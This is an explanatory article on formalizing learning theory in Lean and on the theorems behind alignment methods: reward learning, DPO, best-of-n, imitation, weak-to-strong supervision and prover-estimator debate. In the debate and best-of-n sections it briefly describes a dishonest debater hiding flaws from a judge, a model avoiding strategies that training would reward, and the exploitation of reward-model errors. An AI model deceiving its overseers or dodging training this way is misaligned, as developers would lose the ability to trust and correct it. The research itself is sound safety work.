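# Machine-checking the learning theory that alignment methods rely on

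## What does a computer check when it checks a theorem about learning?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases. Many methods in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, depend on fitted rules working on new cases. Developers collect human judgements on a limited number of answers, fit a model to those judgements, and then use the model to judge other answers. When there is a mathematical argument for this, it is usually a theorem of learning theory.

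Theorems about learning have long proofs, and some published proofs are wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in which one major result is entirely wrong, according to its erratum. It also cites a standard textbook whose second version repairs a major gap in the first. A proof assistant is a program meant to prevent such errors. Formalization means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in the program's formal language. The program then checks every step of each proof against the rules of logic.

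According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Most recent formalizations of learning theory also use Lean. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is an older system with a closely related logic, and several early formalizations of the mathematics behind reinforcement learning use it. Isabelle has a different logic and protects its core through the type system of the programming language it is implemented in. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) defends this design in a comparison with Lean's.

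### The simplest generalization bound

For a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, one data point z consists of a question, two answers and the person's choice. The data distribution D is the probability distribution that such points come from. Independent sampling means that each of the n points in the training sample comes from D without influence from the others. A prediction rule h incurs a loss between 0 and 1 on each point; here the loss is 1 if h predicts the wrong choice and 0 if it predicts the right one. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learning method chooses from.

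The empirical risk of h is its average loss on the training sample, and the population risk is its expected loss on a new point from D. For the reward model, these are its error rates on the comparisons the developers have and on new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the gap between the two risks with high probability.

Consider first a single rule that the developers fixed before they saw any data. Its losses on the sample are n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their expected value is the population risk. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for any t > 0,

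```
P( |empirical risk − population risk| > t )  ≤  2 exp(−2 n t²)
```

This is a concentration inequality, a bound on the probability that a random quantity lies far from its expected value. The proof uses the exponential of s times the sum of all n deviations (each loss minus the population risk), where s is any positive number. If the average deviation is at least t, this exponential is at least exp(s n t). By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is that large is at most its expected value divided by exp(s n t). The losses are independent, so the expected value is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(s²/8) because each loss lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(n s²/8 − s n t). This bound is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2 n t²). The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, and adding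 the two bounds gives the factor 2.

Learning methods do not fix the rule in advance, however. They look at the sample and pick a rule that did well on it, which favours rules that got lucky. The standard remedy is to demand that every rule in the class be close to its population risk at once. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so for a finite class with |H| rules

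```
P( some h in H has a gap larger than t )  ≤  2 |H| exp(−2 n t²)
```

Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability d and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule in H has a gap of at most

```
sqrt( log(2|H|/d) / (2n) )
```

where log is the natural logarithm. However the learner makes its choice, the guarantee covers the rule it ends up with.

With 1,000 rules, d = 0.05 and n = 10,000 comparisons, 2|H|/d is 40,000, its logarithm is about 10.6, and the bound is about 0.023. A rule that errs on 20% of the sample then errs on between 17.7% and 22.3% of new cases, with 95% confidence. The bound would be 0.014 for one fixed rule and 0.030 for a million rules, so it grows slowly with the number of rules.

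For a large neural network, the bound is true but too loose to be useful. The theorem applies to a model with a billion 16-bit parameters because the model has finitely many possible settings. But the logarithm of the number of settings is about 11 billion, so with a million comparisons the bound on the gap is roughly 74, while the loss cannot exceed 1. Sharper bounds replace the count of rules with a finer measure of the class's flexibility, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules can match random plus and minus signs.

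### The same bound in Lean

In Lean the finite-class bound looks roughly like this (an uncompiled illustration):

```lean
theorem finite_class_bound
    {Z H : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Z] [Fintype H]
    (D : Measure Z) [IsProbabilityMeasure D]
    (loss : H → Z → ℝ)
    (h_meas  : ∀ h, Measurable (loss h))
    (h_range : ∀ h z, 0 ≤ loss h z ∧ loss h z ≤ 1)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (d : ℝ) (hd : 0 < d) :
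    (Measure.pi (fun _ : Fin n => D)).real
      {S | ∀ h, |(∑ i, loss h (S i)) / n - (∫ z, loss h z ∂D)|
             ≤ √(Real.log (2 * Fintype.card H / d) / (2 * n))}
      ≥ 1 - d := by
  sorry
```

Everything before the last colon of the heading introduces the theorem's objects and assumptions. Z is the type of data points and H is the type of rules, where a type is the kind of thing an object is. `MeasurableSpace Z` specifies which sets of data points can have a probability, and `Fintype H` makes the class of rules finite. D is a measure on Z, and `IsProbabilityMeasure` requires its total mass to be 1. The loss takes a rule and a data point and returns a real number.

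The named hypotheses come next. `h_meas` requires measurability, the technical condition a function must meet before it can have an expectation. Papers often don't mention this condition. `h_range` requires every loss to be between 0 and 1, `hn` requires at least one data point, and `hd` requires d to be positive.

The hypothesis `hn` is essential because Lean's library gives many undefined expressions, including division by zero, a default value, typically 0. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, warn that this can hide boundary cases. With n = 0, both the empirical risk and the square root would be 0, and the theorem would assert that every rule has a population risk of exactly zero. Lean also returns 0 when a function has no integral, so without `h_meas` the "population risk" in the conclusion could be a meaningless zero.

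In the conclusion, `Measure.pi` combines n copies of D into the distribution of a whole sample S. The braces collect the samples for which, for every rule h, the average loss on S differs from the expected loss under D by at most the square root. `.real` gives the probability of that collection as an ordinary number, and the last line states that this probability is at least 1 − d.

`Measure.pi` already expresses the assumption that the draws are independent, since a product of copies of D is the distribution of independent draws, so the hypotheses don't state it separately. They also don't require d < 1, because for d ≥ 1 the theorem only claims that a probability is at least zero or some negative number, which is always true.

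### What the proof kernel does

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has the claimed type. De Moura's lecture slides *Lean* (2026) use the example that 3 is odd, meaning that some k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. A proof consists of a number k and evidence that the equation holds for it. Lean accepts the proof that offers k = 1 and rejects the one that offers k = 2, since 2·2 + 1 is 5.

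Larger statements work the same way. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "for every h" is a function that returns a proof for each h. So a theorem with hypotheses is a function that takes proofs of those hypotheses as inputs. Anyone who applies the finite-class bound to a particular loss in a later proof must supply a proof that the loss is measurable and stays between 0 and 1, or Lean will reject the step.

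A program called the proof kernel makes these checks. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, according to Freer and Subramanian. People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, short commands that search for a proof and assemble the term, or they have an AI system write the tactics. Neither the tactics nor the AI system needs to be trustworthy. The Lean Language Reference, the system's manual, explains that every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

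Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, supplies most of the rest. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code in it. A proof can cite any of these theorems without proving it again. The definitions matter just as much for the finite-class bound, because "measure", "integral", "log" and the square root all mean what Mathlib defines them to mean. A reader who wants to know exactly what the theorem states has to read those definitions.

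The word `sorry` at the end of the example is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, which lets people work on the parts of a long argument in any order. A finished development contains no `sorry`. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and users can declare their own. For example, someone could declare Hoeffding's inequality as an axiom and derive the finite-class bound from it. Lean would accept the derivation, but this would establish the bound only if the axiom, as written, is true.

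Both are easy to detect with a single command, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems it relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running it because the editor's usual mark of success appears even when a theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof contains `sorry`. A clean result lists no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another governs the construction that treats related objects as equal, and the third, choice, allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty type.

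### Why nobody has to read the proof

Readers therefore have to study the statement and the definitions it uses, but they don't need to read the proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. In the most extreme case so far, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

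The people checking the proof did not need to follow its argument. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

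These checks are only as reliable as the proof kernel, and proof kernels have had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traced the error to a missing check in the program, not a flaw in the underlying logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a second, unrelated bug.

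People drew different lessons from this. The Machine Logic post says its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof kernel, and doubted that storing complete proofs for such checkers is worth the memory. De Moura replied in effect that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through. De Moura has the stronger argument on this example, because nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug and the current version did not share Lean's. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Lean came with a proof kernel that has its own machine-checked proof of consistency, relative to set theory. For a learning theory theorem whose authors are acting in good faith, an undiscovered kernel bug is a remote worry compared with the ones that follow.

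### Three separate questions

A computer checks whether a theorem's proof establishes its statement. This leaves open whether the statement means what its author intended and whether its hypotheses hold in the world.

The second question is about faithfulness. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People tend to notice a mistake like this because nobody can prove the statement.

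An error is harder to notice when the statement is true but isn't the one intended. Suppose the Lean example had `∀ h` in front of the probability instead of inside the braces. The theorem would then guarantee only that, for any one rule, most samples give a small gap. Hoeffding's inequality proves this without a union bound, and the proof kernel would accept it. The symbols are nearly the same, but the result would no longer apply to a rule that the learner picked after looking at the data, which is the only case of practical interest. No proof kernel can catch this because, as Freer and Subramanian put it, Lean has no access to mathematical intent. Someone has to read the statement, though there are ways to make that reading more reliable.

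The third question lies outside mathematics. Nothing in Lean connects the symbol D to the comparisons in a company's database. If the same few people supplied most of the judgements, the comparisons may not be independent. Developers also typically use a reward model to train another model, which then produces answers unlike those in the sample. Those answers come from a different distribution, so the bound does not apply to them, however low the error rate on the original one.

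Formalization makes every assumption explicit. Zhang's checked theorem on Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning method, requires finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for choosing actions while learning, and step sizes that shrink at a rate within a stated range. Zhang describes that range as an artefact of the proof technique, and expects that allowing the policy to change during learning would require major changes to the framework. Zhang also thinks there is a good chance that published results for infinite state spaces need more assumptions than they list.

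## Which theorems about learning do alignment methods rely on?

The standard way to make a language model follow human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train it to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Other methods train a model on demonstrations, on labels from a weaker supervisor, or on the outcome of debates between two AI systems. Theorists have proved theorems about each of these methods. Some of the theorems shaped the method's design, and others were proved after the method was already in use.

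### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In it, each answer y to a question x has a score r(x, y), and a person prefers y to y′ with probability

```
P( y preferred to y′ )  =  σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ),    σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))
```

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

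The bound in the previous section limits how often a fitted model mispredicts people's choices. Developers who train against the reward model need more than that, because they need its scores to be close to the true ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, state such a result for a reward that is a weighted sum of k known features of the answer. With probability at least 1 − d over n comparisons, the error is at most a constant times

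```
sqrt( (k + log(1/d)) / n )
```

Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound. "Error" here means the root-mean-square error in score differences over the pairs of answers in the data set.

That definition limits the theorem's use for safety. If the data set contains few answers of some kind, their scores can be badly wrong while the average error stays small. Training then favours the answers with the highest fitted scores, including those that score highly by mistake. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons there are cases in which always choosing the top-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward compared with the best choice. A pessimistic variant, which lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly, achieves the rate above if the data cover good answers well enough.

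A more general bound makes the role of coverage explicit, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). It applies to any bounded class of reward functions that contains the true one. The mean squared error in score differences on a chosen test distribution is at most a constant times

```
( Rademacher complexity + constant · sqrt( log(2/d) / n ) )  /  connectivity
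```

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs distinguish reward functions that disagree on the test distribution. If two functions in the class agree on every compared pair but differ on test answers, the connectivity is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound's generality comes with a slower rate. It limits the squared error, so the bound on the error itself falls only as the inverse fourth root of n.

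Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, and the one trained on SHP was right 78% of the time. The models trained on the two data sets that emphasize safety, which had the lowest connectivity to the test questions, were right 74% and 75% of the time. However, there were only four data sets, and the model trained on the less connected safety set did slightly better than the model trained on the other.

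All of this assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula holds when the data source produces the preferred and rejected answers independently for each question. It may fail when, for example, someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one. Training then converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, which can be wrong about the true preferences however much data there is. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also considers inattentive labellers. If people barely look at a comparison, they choose nearly at random between answers of very different quality, just as they would between answers of similar quality. Without a minimum level of attention, no fixed number of labels guarantees even that the fitted model ranks two answers correctly.

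The proof of a lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains the kind of error that a proof kernel catches. The lemma covers a finite class of reward functions. Its proof bounds the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, then converts them into squared errors in score differences, using the fact that the slope of σ is at least 1/(2e). The conversion factor for squared errors should be (2e)², about 29.6, but the proof uses 2e, about 5.4. Because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, any factor below 16 is wrong. Correcting the error changes a constant but not the rate.

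Current practice depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry model and very little on the error bounds. Developers use the model's likelihood as their training loss. They fit large networks whose features change during training, whereas Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed. Developers judge the result on benchmarks and comparisons held back from training.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

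Because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, RLHF penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. For a fixed question, let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

```
J(p)  =  Σ p(y) r(y)  −  b · KL(p ‖ p0),      KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p0(y) )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The number b > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has an explicit formula:

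```
p*(y)  =  p0(y) exp( r(y)/b ) / Z,      Z = Σ p0(y) exp( r(y)/b )
```

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = b log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + b log Z. Substituting this into J(p) and collecting terms gives

```
J(p)  =  b log Z  −  b · KL(p ‖ p*)
```

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = p*. The proof needs Z to be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee. An answer that the starting model never gives also has probability zero under p*.

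Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The optimum gives the good answer 45% of the time with b = 0.5 and 86% of the time with b = 0.25.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this formula into a training method. Z is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

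```
r(y) − r(y′)  =  b log( p*(y)/p0(y) )  −  b log( p*(y′)/p0(y′) )
```

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models assign. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula, replaces p* with the model in training, and adjusts that model until the recorded human choices are as probable as possible. This needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, states that this simplification involves no loss of generality.

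The two methods share an optimum if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and cover all answers, and the network can represent p*. If the network can't represent p*, DPO finds the closest fit among the rewards the network can express, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). That fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The example with b = 0.5 violates this condition, since people choose the good answer 73% of the time and the optimum gives it only 45%. But neither the derivation above nor the corresponding equation in their paper uses the condition, and DPO's target in this example is also 45%. The condition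 identifies when the shared optimum ranks answers as people do, but it doesn't distinguish the methods. Their claim about training is better supported. A model that has raised the good answer's probability from 10% to 30% has reduced its DPO loss but still gives the worse answer a higher probability.

DPO depends on a theorem more directly than any other method here, because its loss function comes from the proof. For RLHF, the formula describes the goal but does not guarantee that training reaches it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls generalization the central risk for both methods, because training can push them beyond what the preference data cover.

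### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes no model. The starting model produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The resulting distribution satisfies

```
KL( best-of-n ‖ p0 )  ≤  log n − (n−1)/n
```

All possible answers can be lined up from lowest to highest reward on the interval from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. Drawing an answer then amounts to picking a uniformly random point u in that interval. The best of n answers corresponds to the largest of n such points, which has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence of this density from the uniform one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Many points lead to the same answer, and merging outcomes can only lower a divergence, so this value is an upper bound on the divergence of the best-of-n answer distribution from the original one.

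Many papers had stated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved this with a model that has two equally likely answers. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They proved that the formula is an upper bound when there are finitely many answers and no tied rewards. They also showed that it is off by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so it is nearly exact when every answer is very improbable and n is not too large.

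In a safety argument, the bound supports the claim that the selected answers stay close to what the starting model would have produced. The bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers also use the formula to plot how much reward different methods gain for a given divergence. In those plots, treating the bound as an equality can overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the starting model.

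A small divergence doesn't prevent the procedure from exploiting errors in the reward model. No answer is more than n times as likely under best-of-n as under the starting model. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on ordinary answers, it can therefore reach sqrt(n)·ε on selected ones. (The same reasoning lies behind quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-rated fraction of answers.) Huang, Block and colleagues show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that the shortfall against a better policy is at most a constant times

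```
R · C · log(R/ε) / n   +   sqrt(n) · ε
```

once n is large enough. R is the largest possible reward, and C measures how rarely the starting model gives the better policy's answers. The first term falls as n grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises, and the paper has examples in which the loss really does grow this way. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first improved with n and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

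Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule with a stronger penalty on answers that the starting model rarely gives. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. They note that the KL-penalized optimum can fail to meet this guarantee for every choice of b. Best-of-n became popular because it worked well in tests, and the theorems explaining those results came later.

### Copying an expert

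Developers also train models on demonstrations, in the hope that a model that copies a careful person will be careful too. Suppose the task has T steps, and in situations the expert would meet, the model picks a wrong action with probability ε. One wrong action can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the model may fail at every later step. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils at most T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

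```
expected number of failed steps  ≤  ε · T(T+1)/2
```

For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 500 failed steps.

Interactive correction makes the growth linear. In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the expert labels the situations the model gets into, and the model retrains on all the labels so far. Now ε is the model's error rate in those situations. If the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most u extra steps, the expected loss is at most u·ε·T, or 5 steps in the same example with u = 5. The linear growth depends on this recovery assumption, because u can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that plain copying can also give linear growth under suitable conditions, if the model trains with the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models.

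These bounds give a reason to worry about AI agents on long tasks and to train them on their own attempts. A developer can't use the bounds to calculate how many demonstrations to collect, because nobody knows ε or u for a real agent in advance.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will do better than the supervisor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used small language models as the supervisors and reported that this partly happened.

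Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a bound for this the following year. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor's labels, and S the set of functions the strong model can learn. Training picks the function g in S that is closest to w in mean squared error. If S contains f and is convex (every average of two functions in S is also in S), then

```
error of g  ≤  error of w  −  mean squared difference between g and w
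```

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Since g is the closest point to w in a convex set, the angle at g between w and f is at least a right angle.

The strong model therefore gains at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. If it is flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, it disagrees on nothing and the guaranteed gain is zero. Convexity holds when developers train only a final linear layer, but generally not when they adjust a whole network. The result also ignores sampling error and assumes that training finds the best fit. It explains how the experiments could have worked but is too weak to justify relying on the method. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists weak-to-strong generalization among the methods that still need evidence. In *Learning Theory*, AISI asks when such methods work, how large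 the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit them.

### Online training and debate

A model that behaved well in training can behave differently when the questions change. Online training addresses this by training the model further while people use it. The relevant theorems bound regret, the total value lost compared with an aligned system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound proportional to ρ·k·sqrt(T), assuming a perfect training signal. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most value that one decision can lose, and k is the delay before retraining. With four times as many decisions, the bound on total loss doubles, so the bound on average loss per decision halves.

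Because an average does not show how bad the worst single decision could be, Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. In their example, an AI agent does research for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and is then reset.

The training signal is harder to get right, since people can't always judge a capable system's work. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges only a small part of the dispute. Earlier versions had a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The opponent can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. Finding out which one would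 require factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both sides. An older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this by making the debaters write out the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
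2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's previous probability was too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward if the new probabilities show an error in that direction, and a larger reward for a larger error.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

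A dishonest prover gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself, because the estimator can assign a little doubt to every subclaim, and the prover can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

The main theorem has two halves. Let m be the number of levels of subclaims. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(m+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. For any prover strategy, there is also an estimator, with a limited amount of extra computation, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

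```
(fraction of correct answers) / ρ^(m+1)  +  η
```

where η is a small tolerance. A prover that does as well as an honest one must therefore answer nearly all questions correctly. With η = ε/ρ^(m+1), the prover is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions in every approximate equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side can gain much by changing strategy. The equilibrium here is one in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds.

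The theorem requires that some available model can answer every subclaim that might come up. It also requires stability, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρp of being wrong. A claim about what most studies show has ρ = 4 when two thirds of them support it. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(m+1) of questions. For ρ = 4, m = 5 levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only if each condition fails on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million.

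The definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which used conditional probabilities of the subclaims instead of their separate probabilities. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the mistake.

Buhl and colleagues show where such a theorem would fit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their argument makes four claims:

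- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
- In such an equilibrium, the system is mostly correct.
- The error rate stays low during deployment.
- The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorem supports the second claim, but only if human judgement is reliable. Regret bounds help support the third. The first is the weakest, because a model could avoid trying strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to rule this out robustly. Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch doesn't yet make a strong argument possible. They also report that, in experiments, debate has helped mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

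A proof about the end state of training also fits poorly with established practice in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying systems after they are built, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout design and operation.

### Theorems for more general agents

The theorems so far fix much of the setting in advance, such as the class of reward functions or the way to split a question. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn and act in a complicated world, and to use it to design AI systems that are provably aligned. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and favours simpler ones. AIXI can't be computed, and standard regret bounds don't apply to it.

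Irreversible actions can make low regret impossible. Suppose action A leads to permanent reward and action B to permanent loss in one possible world, and the reverse holds in another. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't learn by trying, because the result of its first action is permanent, so no algorithm has low regret in both worlds. The real world may also match none of the agent's hypotheses, since a realistic agent can't represent a world more complex than itself. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses this second problem by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and seeking guarantees for the worst case in the set.

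The learning-theory agenda of AISI's Alignment Project includes some of the same questions. AISI asks for a class of hypotheses that favours simple explanations and still allows an agent to plan and learn in a reasonable time, and cites two of Kosoy's constructions as examples. Other questions are closer to current systems. One is whether theory can establish a limit on how fast a model forgets safety training during later fine-tuning. Another is whether there is a learning rate at which debate training is certain to reach an honest equilibrium.

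This is a small field. The research overview *Theory* lists six papers under Kosoy's agenda and four under "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a safety method works given enough data, training and model capacity. Companies don't rely on either line of work to train their current models.

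## How much probability theory is in the proof libraries?

Nearly every theorem in the previous section is about a probability or an expected value, so a formal proof of it needs a formal theory of probability. Mathlib's coverage of probability was patchy until recently. Bies (2023) reported finding fairly advanced theorems but no uniform, normal or exponential distribution, in a question on the Lean community's chat server titled *Probability Distributions*. By late 2026 Mathlib had most of the basic theory that learning proofs use, and separate Lean libraries had many of the stronger inequalities.

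### Measures, integrals and samples

Mathlib has had measures and integrals, the formal basis for probabilities and expected values, for years, but applying its theorems about them takes work. Papers often swap a limit and an expected value "by dominated convergence", for instance to show that the gradient of the expected loss is the expected gradient. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) lists what the user must prove to do this in Lean for functions f₁, f₂, … with limit f. Each fₙ must be measurable, some function g must have a finite integral, g must bound the size of every fₙ, and the fₙ must converge to f. The bound and the convergence may fail on a set of measure zero.

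The finite-class bound needs a product of only n measures, but statements about what happens as n grows without limit need a product of infinitely many, which is harder to build. Mathlib derives the infinite product from a more general theorem about data that arrive one step at a time.

### Data that arrive one step at a time

In reinforcement learning the data are not independent, because each action depends on what happened before. The basic tool for analyzing such data is conditional expectation, the expected value of a quantity given partial information. The definition determines it only up to events of probability zero, which becomes awkward when a proof combines many conditional expectations.

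Mathlib gets around this with transition kernels, which Degenne (2025) describes in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*. In Degenne's example, a transition kernel turns today's weather into a distribution over tomorrow's, where good weather has probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one. Given a joint distribution of X and Y, Mathlib can also recover a transition kernel that gives the distribution of Y for each value of X. The space of Y must satisfy a mild condition, which the real numbers do. Isabelle and Rocq also have transition kernels, mostly for reasoning about probabilistic programs, but the developments that Degenne compares don't include this recovery step.

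The probability of a finite trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If today is good, the chance of a good day and then a bad one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Almost sure convergence, however, concerns infinite trajectories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem shows that, for any sequence of transition kernels, exactly one distribution over infinite trajectories agrees with the probabilities of all finite trajectories. Each kernel may depend on the whole history.

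Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, proves it roughly as follows:

1. Give a probability to every event that depends on only finitely many steps, by composing the transition kernels up to the last of those steps.
2. Take a shrinking sequence of such events that no trajectory satisfies all at once, and suppose their probabilities stay above some ε > 0.
3. Then there is a first step from which the conditional probabilities of all the events are still at least ε. From there a second such step exists, and so on.
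4. These steps form a trajectory that satisfies every event, which is a contradiction. So the probabilities must shrink to zero.
5. An older result, Carathéodory's extension theorem, then extends the probabilities to all measurable sets of infinite trajectories.

The mathematics is standard, and most of the difficulty came from Lean's types. (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are the same space on paper but different types in Lean, so composing three transition kernels in two different orders gives objects that Lean can't compare without explicit conversions. Johannes Hölzl had formalized the theorem in Isabelle in 2017. Isabelle has no dependent types (types that vary with a value, such as the time step), which avoided this problem but required every step to use the same state space. If every transition kernel ignores the past, the theorem gives the infinite product measure. Rocq had infinite products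 by 2022, through a different proof.

### Martingales and limit theorems

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example. Doob's convergence theorem says that a martingale converges almost surely if the expected size of its terms stays bounded. Many proofs that a learning algorithm converges rely on this theorem, or on versions of it for sequences that drift in one direction on average.

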